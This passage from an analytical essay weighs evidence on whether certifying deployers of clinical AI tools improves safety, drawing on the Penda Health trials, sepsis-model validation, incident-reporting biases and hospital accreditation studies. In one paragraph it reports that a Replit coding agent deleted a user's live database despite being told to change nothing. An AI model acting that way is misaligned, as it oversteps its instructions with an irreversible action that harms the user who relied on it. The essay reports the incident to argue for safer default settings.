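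The results also call for caution because OpenAI paid for the research and its staff helped to analyse the data. The raters also saw only written notes, and the tool encourages clinicians to write fuller notes, so some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care. Two doctors who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. Visits typically took 16 minutes with the tool and 13 without it. Eight days later, 3.8% of the patients in the AI group who answered a follow-up call said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

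OpenAI concluded from the Penda results that model performance is "no longer the limiting factor". That fits the arithmetic of the X-ray example, but OpenAI sells models, so it has an interest in saying that the rest depends on its customers.

### A trial of patient outcomes

A later trial at Penda tested whether the tool improved patients' health. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in 16 clinics to work with or without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. This time nobody added incentives to use it.

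Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the margin of error ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial was too small to establish whether the tool reduces treatment failure. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people (NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*).

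The trial does show that clinicians often did not fully follow the tool's advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged about 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of these cases and partly followed it in another 57.3%. The experts thought clinicians' decisions about whether to follow it were justified in just 28.4% of cases. A more accurate model could have improved the advice only slightly, while staff could have made much better use of it. It is still unknown whether better use would have prevented treatment failures.

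The trial can't show what would happen under a worse deployer, because Penda ran all 16 clinics with the same records system, training and audits. The estimated effect favoured the tool in 14 of the clinics and varied little between them. A typical clinic's odds ratio differed from the average by a factor of about 1.25, although the margin of error allows a factor of almost 2. This variation is between neighbourhoods and patients under one deployer, so its small size doesn't show that the deployer matters little.

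### When the set-up fails

Two patients in Penda's 2025 study died after visits in which AI Consult produced warnings that might have helped. One was a young adult with chest pain whose clinician was in the group without the tool, so the warnings were never displayed. The other was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, whose clinician did have access. The model recommended oxygen and another check of the child's breathing, advice that a test of GPT-4o would have counted as a success. But this was early in the first month, when red warnings did not reliably appear on the screen, and Korom and colleagues could not establish whether the clinician saw them.

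Penda's later trial had a similar but milder fault, in which a misconfigured records system briefly gave some clinicians in the control group access to the tool. The error did no known harm, but a similar mistake could give an AI agent access to a payroll system.

Mistakes with permissions have already caused trouble for companies that use AI agents. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, reported that a coding agent from Replit had deleted the live database of an app he was building, although he had told it to change nothing. Evaluators should look for this failure to follow instructions, and a cautious customer would have kept the agent away from live data. Replit responded by starting to separate test databases from live ones automatically, which protected careless customers as well as careful ones. A developer that chooses safe default settings can sometimes do more for safety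 than a certifier who inspects its customers one by one.

Such cases show that configuration and supervision can determine whether a model does harm. We can't tell from them how often this happens, because companies have little reason to publicise their accidents and nobody knows how many agents run without incident.

### What a hospital can change

Hospitals control some causes of poor results much more than others, and certification can only push a hospital to act on the ones it controls. A certifier can't change how common sepsis is in Cleveland or how old a city hospital's patients are.

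| Cause of poor results | Evidence | What the hospital can do |
|---|---|---|
| Staff don't see or act on warnings | Unresolved red warnings at Penda fell from 35–40% to 20% | Coach staff, track responses, fix slow software |
| Unsuitable alarm threshold | The score that caught 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 to 37 | Set the threshold from local data |
| Outdated model | More than 100 organisations still used Epic's first sepsis model in August 2025 | Switch to the new version |
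| Late blood tests | 10–30% of sepsis cases had no blood count in the first hour | Test sooner, if it has the staff and laboratory |
| Disease rate and mix of patients | Sepsis models did worse in specialist centres | Measure the effect, then adjust or restrict the tool |
| Too few patients for a local test | Smaller hospitals can't tune models reliably | Share data with other hospitals |

A hospital can often limit the harm from a model's errors even when it can't remove their cause. Michigan can't choose its patients, but it can measure how many false alarms the model raises for them and have a nurse check each alarm before it interrupts a doctor. Certification might therefore reduce the harm from case mix if it made hospitals take these steps. It can't make the model accurate for patients on whom the model performs badly, and in that case the right decision may be not to use it.

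Developers can also deal with some of these differences. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* describes work with seven hospitals in which models did better after training suited to the type of hospital. Models for community hospitals benefited most from training on community hospitals' data, but adding more of that data worsened performance at academic hospitals. A developer could sell a version for each type, and each buyer would then have to choose the right one.

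Reviews of medical AI disagree about the main causes of failure, partly because they examine different kinds of failure. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* attributes most failures of predictive accuracy to differences between the patients a model is tested on and those it is later used for. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety* examines whether a tool changes care, and concludes that when one fails, the cause is often the clinical environment. For instance, an accurate warning may reach the wrong person or arrive after the decision has been made.

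The design of a warning seems to matter too. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, a review of 54 randomised trials, found that 10 of the 14 trials of predictive and decision-support tools had positive results. In the other four, the tool frequently interrupted clinicians with an alert that demanded a response. But four trials is a small number, and Penda's red warnings also interrupt people. According to *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision-Making Workflows*, a prediction is more likely to improve outcomes if it comes before staff would have noticed the problem themselves and is tied to a definite action, such as ordering antibiotics. A reviewer could check for both features in an afternoon.

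There is strong evidence that a model's accuracy in one hospital is a poor guide to its accuracy in another, which is a good argument for local validation, whoever carries it out. There is reasonable evidence that a deployer's efforts change how much its staff use a good tool, although the best of it comes from one unusually well-organised company. Nobody has yet shown that those efforts change how many patients are harmed. To test this, researchers would have to give the same model to many organisations and randomly choose which of them get help deploying it.

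Epic's second sepsis model shows that a developer can improve results everywhere at once, but large differences between hospitals remained. Nearly all these findings concern tools that advise doctors, so they have no bearing on the argument that a model able to help build a weapon is dangerous no matter who uses it.

### How many hospitals check

Certification would add little if hospitals already tested their models well. In a study published in January 2025, Paige Nong and colleagues used a 2023 survey of American hospitals and found that 65% used predictive models. Of these, 61% had tested models for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias, Healthcare Dive reported.

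The figures have since improved. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, which uses the same annual survey, reports that the share of hospitals that had evaluated all or most of their models rose between 2023 and 2024, from 62.6% to 70.7% for accuracy and from 45% to 56.9% for bias. In 2024, 58.1% monitored their models after introducing them. But the share of hospitals that did not know who had developed their models also rose over the same year, from 1.0% to 16.8%, which is hard to reconcile with careful oversight.

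The hospitals reported their own testing, and the survey didn't cover what the tests involved. A test could have meant comparing thousands of predictions with patients' records or just looking at a chart from the vendor. The share of hospitals with a sound local test is probably lower than the share reported.

Money and expertise seem to make a large difference to whether hospitals test their models. Hospitals with higher profit margins and those in larger systems were more likely to do so, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, as were hospitals that built their own models rather than using one from their records supplier. Rural hospitals and those serving deprived areas tested less. Nong told the University of Minnesota, where she works, that hospitals with fewer resources buy products "off the shelf" that "may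 not reflect the needs of local patients". In the 2024 survey, 76% of hospitals in larger systems had tested all or most of their models for accuracy, against 41% of independent hospitals. The gap had widened since the previous year, when the figures were 66% and 44%.

Some small hospitals couldn't test a model properly even with more money. *Community medical centers struggle to produce well-calibrated clinical prediction models* examined a network of one large hospital and two smaller sites, and found that the smaller sites had too few patients to meet the guidelines for adapting a model. A model built at the large hospital ranked patients by risk nearly as well at the smaller sites, but its risk estimates were less accurate there. A doctor at those sites who read "20% risk" couldn't assume that about 20 in 100 such patients would fall ill.

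A hospital would face the same difficulty with the X-ray program. To check, to within five percentage points, that the program catches 90% of lung cancers, the hospital needs about 140 confirmed cases. A hospital that sees 60 lung cancers a year would need more than two years to collect them, and by then the supplier would probably have updated the program. If a certificate requires every applicant to run its own test, small hospitals will either fail or submit tests that prove very little.

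The hospitals that can most easily earn a certificate are therefore likely to be those that already test their models. *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*, in Becker's Hospital Review, also reports that hospitals with the most thorough evaluation practices tended to be more cautious about adopting generative AI. If such hospitals have fewer accidents than others after certification, that may well have been true before they were certified.

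## How to tell whether a certificate predicts or causes safety

An insurer choosing which hospitals to cover only needs to know whether certified hospitals are safer, while a health ministry that wants to make the certificate compulsory needs to know whether certification makes them safer.

The gap between certified and uncertified hospitals has two parts:

observed difference = selection effect + treatment effect

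The selection effect is the gap that would have existed without any certificates. The treatment effect is the change that certification caused in the hospitals that earned it. Suppose certified hospitals average 0.4 serious AI incidents a year and uncertified ones average 0.6. If the certified hospitals would have averaged 0.5 without the certificate, selection and treatment each account for half the gap. But nobody can observe that 0.5, so researchers have to estimate it.

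The two effects can also cancel out. If hospitals with poor records apply, and certification reduces their incidents from 0.7 a year to 0.6, they will look no better than the hospitals that never applied, and the certificate will seem to have had no effect.

### What a certificate tells a buyer

How much a buyer learns from a certificate depends on how well the certifier separates safe deployers from unsafe ones. In this invented example, 200 of 1,000 deployers are unsafe, and one certifier is stricter than the other.

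| | Stricter certifier | Lenient certifier |
|---|---|---|
| Safe deployers with a certificate | 640 of 800 (80%) | 784 of 800 (98%) |
| Unsafe deployers with a certificate | 100 of 200 (50%) | 190 of 200 (95%) |
| Unsafe share of certified deployers | 100 of 740 (13.5%) | 190 of 974 (19.5%) |
| Unsafe share of uncertified deployers | 100 of 260 (38.5%) | 10 of 26 (38.5%) |

A buyer who picks a deployer at random has a 20% chance of getting an unsafe one. Choosing only among those with the stricter certificate cuts the risk to 13.5%, but the lenient certificate cuts it only to 19.5%, which is hardly worth checking for. Both certificates meet Edelman's condition that safe applicants must be more likely than unsafe ones to get the certificate. Meeting the condition shows that a certified deployer is less likely to be unsafe than one picked at random, but not how much less likely.

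Deployers without the lenient certificate are as likely to be unsafe as those without the stricter one, but there are only 26 of them. More skilful reviewers would barely help if the certifier still rejected so few, because even if all 26 were unsafe, 174 of the 974 certified deployers (17.9%) would be too. Buyers would therefore benefit from asking an accreditor how many applicants fail and how many certificates it later withdraws. TRUSTe, which issued website privacy seals, had revoked only two seals in ten years, according to a source that Edelman cites.

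All of this could happen without the certificate changing any deployer. If it changes none, a government that makes all 1,000 apply will still have 200 unsafe deployers. The government could instead use the stricter certificate as a licence and ban deployers that fail it from using AI. That would stop 100 unsafe deployers, but it would also stop 160 safe ones, whose patients would lose any benefit from the AI.

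### Separating selection from treatment

A cross-sectional study compares certified and uncertified hospitals at one point in time. A buyer can use it to see whether certified hospitals are safer, but it doesn't separate the effect of certification from selection, since safer hospitals may be more likely to get certified. Researchers can remove some of the selection effect by adjusting for a hospital's size, its budget and how ill its patients are, but they can't adjust for things they haven't measured, such as whether the chief doctor takes safety seriously.

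A better approach for the regulator is to match each certified hospital with a similar uncertified one and track both before and after certification. Suppose the certified group falls from 0.50 incidents a year to 0.40, while its matches fall from 0.55 to 0.50. The gap of 0.05 before certification is the selection effect. The certified group improved by 0.10 and its matches by 0.05, so the estimated treatment effect is a reduction of 0.05 incidents a year. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) combines it with matching to separate the two effects for a workplace safety standard.

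The method assumes that without certification both groups would have improved by the same amount. That assumption fails if a hospital appoints a new head of safety who applies for the certificate and also fixes problems that have nothing to do with it. It also fails if hospitals apply after an unusually bad year, since the next year would probably have been better anyway. *Resolving Information Asymmetries in Markets*, an evaluation of the environmental standard ISO 14001 at thousands of American factories, found that the size and statistical significance of its results varied substantially with the comparison group and the measure of performance. Researchers should choose both before they see the results.

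An accreditor that can't review every applicant at once can draw lots for the order and use the hospitals still waiting as the comparison group. Those hospitals have also applied, so they should be about as keen as the ones already certified, and they go through the same software updates. Medical researchers call this design a stepped-wedge trial. *Evaluation of a novel device for the management of high blood pressure* describes one in maternity care, in which a computer chose the order at random and each site learned its starting date only two months ahead, in time to arrange training. Such short notice would be harder to manage for an AI certificate, because hospitals may spend many months preparing. They may also fix most of their problems in those months, so a study that counts those months as part of the "before" period will miss part of the certificate's effect.

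In an ordinary randomised trial, such as the one of hospital accreditation in South Africa, chance decides which hospitals enter the programme. With enough hospitals, this brings the selection effect close to zero and leaves the treatment effect. Researchers have to count every hospital in the group it was assigned to, even if it starts preparing and gives up, because dropping those hospitals would reintroduce the selection effect.

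Even a good trial may not settle the ministry's question, because the hospitals in it are volunteers. A reluctant hospital might write the required policies and ignore them, or it might gain more than the volunteers did because it had more to fix. A government that had already decided to make certification compulsory could find out by phasing it in region by region, in random order.

### Why rare harms make proof slow

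Serious incidents are rare in any one hospital, so a study needs many hospitals or many years. If r0 is the yearly number of incidents in a hospital without the certificate and r1 the number with it, a standard formula gives the observation time for each group:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (r0 + r1) / (r0 − r1)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting one that does. To detect a fall from 0.5 incidents a year to 0.4, the study needs 7.84 × 0.9 / 0.01, or about 706 hospital-years in each group. It could get these by observing 353 certified and 353 uncertified hospitals for two years.

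| Incidents per hospital-year without and with the certificate | Hospital-years needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.25 | 94 |
| 0.5 and 0.4 | 706 |
| 0.25 and 0.2 | 1,411 |
| 0.05 and 0.04 | 7,056 |

If a certificate halved incidents, a trial would show it fairly quickly. *Effect of household water treatment with chlorine on diarrhea among children* used the same formula to plan a trial in Ethiopia, but its researchers were counting a common illness and expected to cut it by more than half. Detecting a modest reduction in a rare harm would require a dauntingly large sample.

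They get somewhat worse because hospitals differ. The formula assumes that every hospital in a group has the same underlying rate of incidents. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, give a version that allows for variation between hospitals:

hospitals per group = 1 + (1.96 + 0.84)² × [(r0 + r1) / y + k² × (r0² + r1²)] / (r0 − r1)²

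Here y is the number of years researchers observe each hospital, and k is the standard deviation of the hospitals' rates divided by their average. A k of 0.25 means most hospitals have between half and one and a half times the average rate, as *Universal Testing and Treatment as an HIV Prevention Strategy* explains for infections. With that k, the two-year study needs 374 hospitals in each group instead of 353, and a ten-year study needs 92 instead of 71. With fewer than 22 hospitals in each group, no length of observation would be enough, because watching the same few hospitals for longer doesn't show how others differ from them.

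Most hospitals would replace some of their AI tools even during a two-year study. This matters less than it would in a test of a model, because the certificate covers how a hospital manages whatever tools it has.

Researchers can get an answer sooner by counting something more common than serious incidents. If each hospital sees 60 lung cancers a year and its X-ray program misses six, a study could detect a fall to five misses with about 118 hospitals in each group, observed for one year, even after allowing for the same variation. However, someone has to find the missed cancers. A study of how fast radiologists respond to alarms would be quicker still, but faster responses may not mean healthier patients. Similarly, nobody has shown that Penda Health's patients did better once its clinicians dealt with more warnings.

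### Better hospitals may report more incidents

The calculations so far assume that researchers know how many incidents occurred, but they usually know only how many were reported. Suppose one hospital makes 10 errors with AI and reports eight, while another makes 20 and reports four. The first hospital is safer, but it looks twice as dangerous if researchers compare reported errors.

Certification could make this worse, because a good certification programme should train staff to notice and report errors. If it cuts errors by 20% and raises the share that staff report from 40% to 60%, the number of reports rises by 20%. A randomised trial would not solve the problem, because random assignment makes the two groups alike at the start, but certification then changes how the hospitals count errors.

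Such counts are a poor measure of safety, as English hospitals have shown. The hospitals sent the national reporting system 66,931 reports of patient safety incidents between 2003 and 2005, and by 2013 they were sending about 1.09 million a year. They can't have become that much more dangerous. *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety* (Howell, Burns and colleagues, 2015) compared hospitals' reporting rates with their death rates and found essentially no relationship (a correlation of −0.01, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match). Hospitals reported more where staff said that management encouraged it (0.26) and less where staff said that management punished people involved in incidents (−0.18). These weak correlations suggest that reporting rates partly measure how safe staff feel reporting incidents. The paper advises against using the rates to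 judge hospitals' safety, as English regulators were doing at the time.

Hospitals that look harder for harm find more of it, even if everyone reports honestly. *Evaluation of surveillance bias* (Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues, 2013) studied blood clots, which doctors often find only by scanning for them. Hospitals with higher quality scores gave more patients preventive treatment, yet had higher clot rates after adjustment for patients' risks. Clot rates were also higher in hospitals that did more scans.

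Hospitals fail to record much of the harm that patients suffer. For *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) checked whether hospitals' own systems contained cases of harm that the office had identified itself. Of 266 cases at 154 hospitals, 49% were missing and another 16% were unclear, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. In nearly half of the missed cases, staff had not thought of the event as harm.

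If certified and uncertified hospitals both missed half of their incidents, a study would need twice as many hospital-years, as in the table's third row. It would be worse if one group recorded a larger share of its incidents than the other, because more data would only make researchers more confident in the wrong answer.

Compulsory reporting doesn't guarantee better figures. According to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, hospitals had to report 15 of the recorded cases to outside authorities but reported only five. The numbers are small, but they suggest that merely requiring certified hospitals to report AI errors may leave many unreported.

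### Where data on AI harm could come from

ECRI (2026), a patient safety nonprofit, has collected reports of faulty medical devices through its Problem Reporting Network since 1972, and on 25 August 2026 it extended the network to AI. American hospitals and clinicians can now report, free and in confidence, a wrong output or unsafe behaviour by an AI tool, whether it reached a patient or someone caught it first. ECRI's engineers and clinicians investigate each report and tell the sender what they found. If they find a danger, they warn manufacturers, other hospitals and regulators.

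ECRI says that no central system in health care tracks how often AI tools go wrong or how often their errors reach patients. It surveyed 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality, safety or compliance, about the past year. Of these, 31% had seen an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% weren't sure. Nine per cent said that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The survey is too small to give a national rate, but the share who weren't sure suggests that any system that relies on people to recognise errors could miss some.

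The network is well suited to discovering new kinds of failure. If a faulty update makes an AI tool mix up patients in three hospitals, ECRI may spot the pattern before any of them does. The network is much less suited to comparing certified hospitals with others, because reporting is voluntary and a count of errors means little without the number of times staff used the tool. ECRI could make its reports more useful by matching them with accreditors' lists of certificate holders and publishing only the totals, which would keep the hospitals' names confidential. But a lower total for certified hospitals could still mean either that they are safer or that they are less willing to report errors.

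Measuring every hospital in the same way would be better. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI's president, Marcus Schabacker, said in November that the FDA had given ECRI a contract to help develop a method for evaluating AI devices. The method is meant to track a device's performance over time where clinicians use it. Schabacker was still looking for hospitals to take part and gave no timetable. If only enthusiastic hospitals join, the results will reveal little about the rest.

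For the X-ray program, researchers could start from patients instead of reports. They could take everyone in a cancer registry who was newly diagnosed with lung cancer, find any chest X-rays from the previous two years, and ask radiologists to look for the tumour without knowing which hospitals hold certificates. They could then check the program's logs to see how it had ranked each scan. This would catch errors that the hospital never noticed, but it would take a lot of radiologists' time and would miss tumours that nobody has diagnosed yet.

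Whichever source they use, researchers need figures from before certification and a comparison group of uncertified hospitals. Both are easier to get now, while few hospitals are certified, than they will be if most large hospital groups have gone through a review by 2029.

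## Whether accredited hospitals have better patient outcomes

Hospital accreditors have had much longer than AI certifiers to build up a record. *A systematic review of hospital accreditation* (Brubakk, Vist and colleagues, 2015) reports that the American College of Surgeons started the first programme about a century ago and that more than 70 countries now use accreditation. An accreditor can help patients only if the hospital meets more of the standards, its staff then give better care, and that care makes patients healthier. *External inspection of compliance with standards for improved healthcare outcomes* (Flodgren, Gonçalves-Bradley and Pomey, 2016), a review for the medical research network Cochrane, points out that an inspection has less direct influence on each later step. A study may therefore correctly find a large effect on compliance and none on deaths.

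### A trial in 20 South African hospitals

Reviewers have found only one randomised trial of hospital accreditation. It took place in 20 public hospitals in KwaZulu-Natal, South Africa, and was published in 2003. Ten randomly chosen hospitals joined the programme of COHSASA, the region's accreditor. The other ten got no help or feedback until the trial ended.

Before each inspection, COHSASA's staff explained the standards, helped the hospital to assess itself, sent it a written report on its shortcomings and helped to fix them. A separate team, usually a doctor, a nurse and an administrator, then spent about three days checking the results. One of the largest hospitals dropped out halfway through, so the researchers removed a control hospital of similar size to keep the groups comparable. This left nine hospitals in each group.

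The average compliance score rose from 48% to 78% in the accreditation group and stayed at 43% in the control group. COHSASA had classed 424 of the criteria as critical, in areas such as maternity care, operating theatres and resuscitation. On these, the score rose from 38% to 76% in the accreditation group and from 37% to 38% in the control group. But only one of the nine hospitals earned full accreditation during the trial.

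An independent research team measured eight other indicators of quality, including patient satisfaction, completeness of medical records, labelling of medicines and hospital cleanliness. The median improvement, compared with the control hospitals, was 2.4 percentage points. Only nurses' opinion of the quality of care showed a statistically significant difference. Most of that difference came from a fall in the control hospitals, from 60.8% to 56.5%, while the accreditation group rose by 1.5 points. With eight independent indicators, there is about a one in three chance that at least one will look significant by luck alone.

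The timing of the measurements may have hidden some of the improvement, though sceptics could take this as a clear case of hospitals learning to satisfy an accreditor without getting much better. Developing the indicators took so long that the team first measured them more than seven months after COHSASA's first survey, when the accreditation group may already have made its easiest gains, and then measured them again only about nine months later. Brubakk and colleagues report that the researchers cut the follow-up short because the control hospitals wanted the programme too.

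The trial can't show whether accreditation saves lives. The researchers planned to count surgical wound infections and newborn deaths, but dropped these measures because the hospitals' figures weren't comparable. Even with comparable figures, nine hospitals in each group would probably have been too few to detect a modest change in deaths.

Flodgren and colleagues rate the certainty of all the trial's results as very low, including the rise in compliance. COHSASA's own surveyors, or teams it had hired, scored both groups, and they may have known which hospitals had joined the programme. They also first surveyed the control hospitals about three months later than the others. These weaknesses are unlikely to explain all of the 30-point gain, because COHSASA had spent months helping the hospitals meet its standards and a rise in their scores was to be expected.

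The hospitals were also very poorly equipped at the start, and more than half of them lacked soap and paper towels. An inspection that leads a hospital to supply soap probably does some good, but a well-equipped hospital has fewer such easy improvements to make.

### Infection inspections in England

England's inspections for hospital infections had stronger enforcement. The Healthcare Commission, then the government's inspector of hospitals, checked whether NHS hospital trusts were following a new legal code on preventing infections. It told each trust that an inspection could come at any time in the next three months. If inspectors found a serious breach, they could issue an improvement notice, which they lifted only after the trust had corrected the breach. Trusts could not opt out, so the programme included hospitals that would not have volunteered.

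Flodgren and colleagues tested whether the inspections worked using quarterly counts of MRSA, an infection that resists many antibiotics, from all 168 trusts. The counts covered the year before the programme began and the two years after. MRSA was already falling by about 108 cases a quarter before the inspections, and fell by about 83 a quarter afterwards. That difference could easily be due to chance.

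The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a useful effect. Two years into the inspections, there were about 70 more MRSA cases a quarter than the earlier trend predicted, but the margin of error ran from 251 fewer to 391 more. Cases also could not keep falling by 108 a quarter indefinitely, so some slowdown was likely with or without inspections. The NHS was fighting MRSA in several other ways at the time, so even a faster decline would have been hard to attribute to the inspections.

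### Accredited hospitals in the United States

*The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare* (Hussein, Pavlova and colleagues, 2021) reviews 76 studies, the largest of which covers 4,400 American hospitals. Of these, 3,337 were accredited, mostly by the Joint Commission, and state officials inspected the other 1,063. The researchers followed 4.2 million patients aged 65 and over admitted for one of 15 common medical conditions or six common operations.

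| | Accredited hospitals | State-inspected hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days, operations | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, operations | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' rating, in stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

Only the differences in medical readmissions and patients' ratings were statistically significant, and the ratings were higher for the state-inspected hospitals. The researchers concluded that accreditation is not associated with lower mortality.

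Accreditors can fairly object to that conclusion. The gap in medical deaths is four per 1,000 patients, which would matter a great deal if accreditation had caused it. The gap would be statistically significant by the usual test (p = 0.03), and it fell short only because the researchers had set a stricter threshold in advance. A stricter threshold is reasonable when comparing several outcomes, but narrowly missing it is not evidence that the true difference is zero.

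Accreditors can also object to the comparison group. An American hospital that wants to treat Medicare patients must either get accredited or pass a state inspection, so the study compares accredited hospitals with state-inspected ones. Outside inspection might help both groups equally, and the study would not show it. But the study does undermine the claim that a hospital gains much by paying for an accreditor instead of relying on the state.

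The choice of accreditor doesn't seem to matter much either. In the same study, patients of hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission were no less likely to die or to return to hospital than patients of hospitals with other accreditors. *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes* (Kayfes, 2026) compared 946 large hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission with 97 accredited by DNV. The Joint Commission surveys a hospital every three years, while DNV visits every year and requires the hospital to meet the quality management standard ISO 9001. Yet the two groups did not differ significantly on 23 of 24 public measures, including infections, deaths, readmissions and the government's overall star rating.

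The exception was the death rate from heart failure, which was 11.1% in hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission and 11.7% in those accredited by DNV. With 24 comparisons, chance alone would produce about one such result. Kayfes didn't adjust for differences between the hospitals, such as whether they train doctors, so the comparison could have missed a real advantage for one accreditor. Since every hospital in the comparison was accredited, the results don't show whether accreditation is better than none.

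Another American example shows a clear selection effect. The Joint Commission certifies hospitals as stroke centres. A study that Brubakk and colleagues discuss found that, before the scheme existed, the hospitals that later earned the certificate already had better results for stroke patients than the others.

### Denmark's compulsory programme

Danish researchers have published the most detailed evidence, because Denmark eventually made every public hospital take part in accreditation and keeps national records of patients' treatment and deaths. Hospitals in the capital had volunteered in 2002, and hospitals in Southern Jutland followed in 2004, according to *Accreditation and the development of process performance measures*.

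Bogh, Falstie-Jensen and colleagues (2015), in *Accreditation and improvement in process quality of care*, measured the share of recommended care steps that 27,273 patients with strokes, heart failure or ulcers received. That share rose by 9.9 percentage points in hospitals that had volunteered for accreditation and by 13.7 points in hospitals without it. Hospitals with low scores have more room to improve, which may explain why those without accreditation gained more.

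The compulsory programme began in 2009 with 104 standards, ranging from management to the treatment of particular diseases. Surveyors were to visit every three years, and a hospital could pass, pass with comments or fail. *Improvement in quality of hospital care during accreditation* (2016) tracked 1.6 million steps in patients' care over 269 weeks, before, during and after the first round. Care improved throughout. It improved slightly faster during accreditation than before, but the difference could have been due to chance.

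The change was clearer for the kinds of care in which hospitals had been missing their targets. For these, the odds that a patient would receive a recommended step grew by an extra 0.6% a week during accreditation. Half a year of this extra growth would raise the share of patients who received a step from 80% to about 82%, on top of the existing trend. Afterwards, care kept improving, but more slowly.

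Accreditation may plausibly help most where care is poor, but poor care can also improve without it. Hospitals tend to work hardest on their worst figures whether or not an accreditor is coming, and unusually bad results often improve on their own. The paper concludes that its findings support the view that accreditation improves care. That is fair for care that had been below target, but the main result gives it little support.

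### Fewer deaths at fully accredited hospitals

The best-known Danish result on deaths comes from Falstie-Jensen's doctoral thesis, *Hospital accreditation*, which compared 11 hospitals that won full accreditation in the first round with 20 that won only partial accreditation. The mortality figures cover 276,980 patients with the 80 diagnoses that account for most deaths soon after admission.

| | Full accreditation | Partial accreditation | Significant after adjustment? |
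|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended steps that patients received | 89.5% | 88.1% | Yes |
| Patients who received every recommended step | 67.2% | 62.6% | Yes |
| Deaths within 30 days | 4.14% | 4.28% | Yes |
| Average stay in hospital | 4.51 days | 4.54 days | Yes |
| Emergency readmissions | 13.7% | 12.7% | No |

Aarhus University's announcement, *Fewer patients die at fully accredited hospitals*, reported about 17% lower mortality at those hospitals. This figure is the reduction in the odds of death after adjustment for age, sex, other illnesses, diagnosis, marital status and type of admission, and corresponds to about seven fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. The raw difference is only 1.4 deaths per 1,000, so the adjustment makes the gap about five times as large.

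Falstie-Jensen thinks unknown differences between patients are unlikely to overturn the result, because adjusting for six known differences strengthened it. But the national records don't show how severe each patient's illness was, which strongly affects the risk of death. Differences in record-keeping could also bias the result. A hospital that carefully notes every patient's other illnesses may do well on an accreditor's documentation standards, and its patients will look sicker on paper than equally ill patients elsewhere, so the adjustment would give it too much credit. Nobody has shown that this happened in Denmark, but it is a risk whenever a result depends so heavily on adjustment.

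The timing is a bigger problem for the claim that accreditation saved lives. The thesis uses a year of patients from each hospital, and most of them had left before the hospital learned its result, so winning full accreditation can't have helped them. Preparing for the survey might have, but all 31 hospitals had to prepare. The simplest explanation is that the surveyors recognised hospitals that were already better. That would be useful to an insurer, but not to a health ministry deciding whether to make accreditation compulsory. The accreditor also helped pay for the research and had previously employed Falstie-Jensen.

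The results also changed with the pass mark. When Falstie-Jensen regraded the same surveys by the stricter 2012 rules, the difference in deaths between full and partial accreditation was no longer statistically significant. But two hospitals dropped into the lowest category, and the odds of death there were 18% higher than in the partially accredited hospitals. Their patients also received only 81% of the recommended steps in their care, compared with 89% in the other two groups. Two hospitals are too few to establish a general pattern. If the pattern is real, surveyors are better at spotting the worst hospitals than at ranking the rest, and the programme made poor use of this skill, because it accredited both hospitals under the original rules.

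A later study, *Consecutive cycles of hospital accreditation* (Falstie-Jensen, Bogh and Johnsen, 2018), compared hospitals that did well in two consecutive accreditation rounds with hospitals that did badly in both, covering 2012 to 2015. In the hospitals that did well, 3.95% of patients died within 30 days, against 4.39% in those that did badly. After adjustment, the odds of death were 26% higher in the hospitals that did badly. Two surveys that agree are better evidence about a hospital than one, and the raw gap was also larger than in the earlier study.

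If meeting the standards saves lives, better treatment should explain such a gap. *Consecutive cycles of accreditation and quality of in-hospital care*, by the same three researchers (Falstie-Jensen, Bogh and Johnsen), examined more than half a million steps in patients' care and found no significant difference in care between hospitals with high and low compliance over both rounds. In the second round alone, patients in fully accredited hospitals received more of the recommended care. The study covered only five conditions, so better treatment of other conditions may have saved lives. The gap may also exist because the two groups of hospitals had different patients.

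### Which standards mattered

Accreditors say that their standards rest on evidence, and many of the standards do. But evidence that a practice helps patients doesn't show that inspecting hospitals for it helps them, since a hospital can pass a survey with a policy that few of its doctors follow. Researchers can test whether a standard is worth inspecting for by comparing the patients of hospitals that meet it with those of hospitals that don't.

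Falstie-Jensen compared hospitals that met a given Danish standard with those that didn't, for several standards picked in advance as the most likely to matter. Hospitals that met the risk management standard gave patients 89% of the recommended care, while those that fell short gave 77%. Standards on managing documents, keeping patients' records and training staff had no clear link with the care patients received. This fits the sceptics' suspicion that paperwork standards do little for patients, but doesn't prove it.

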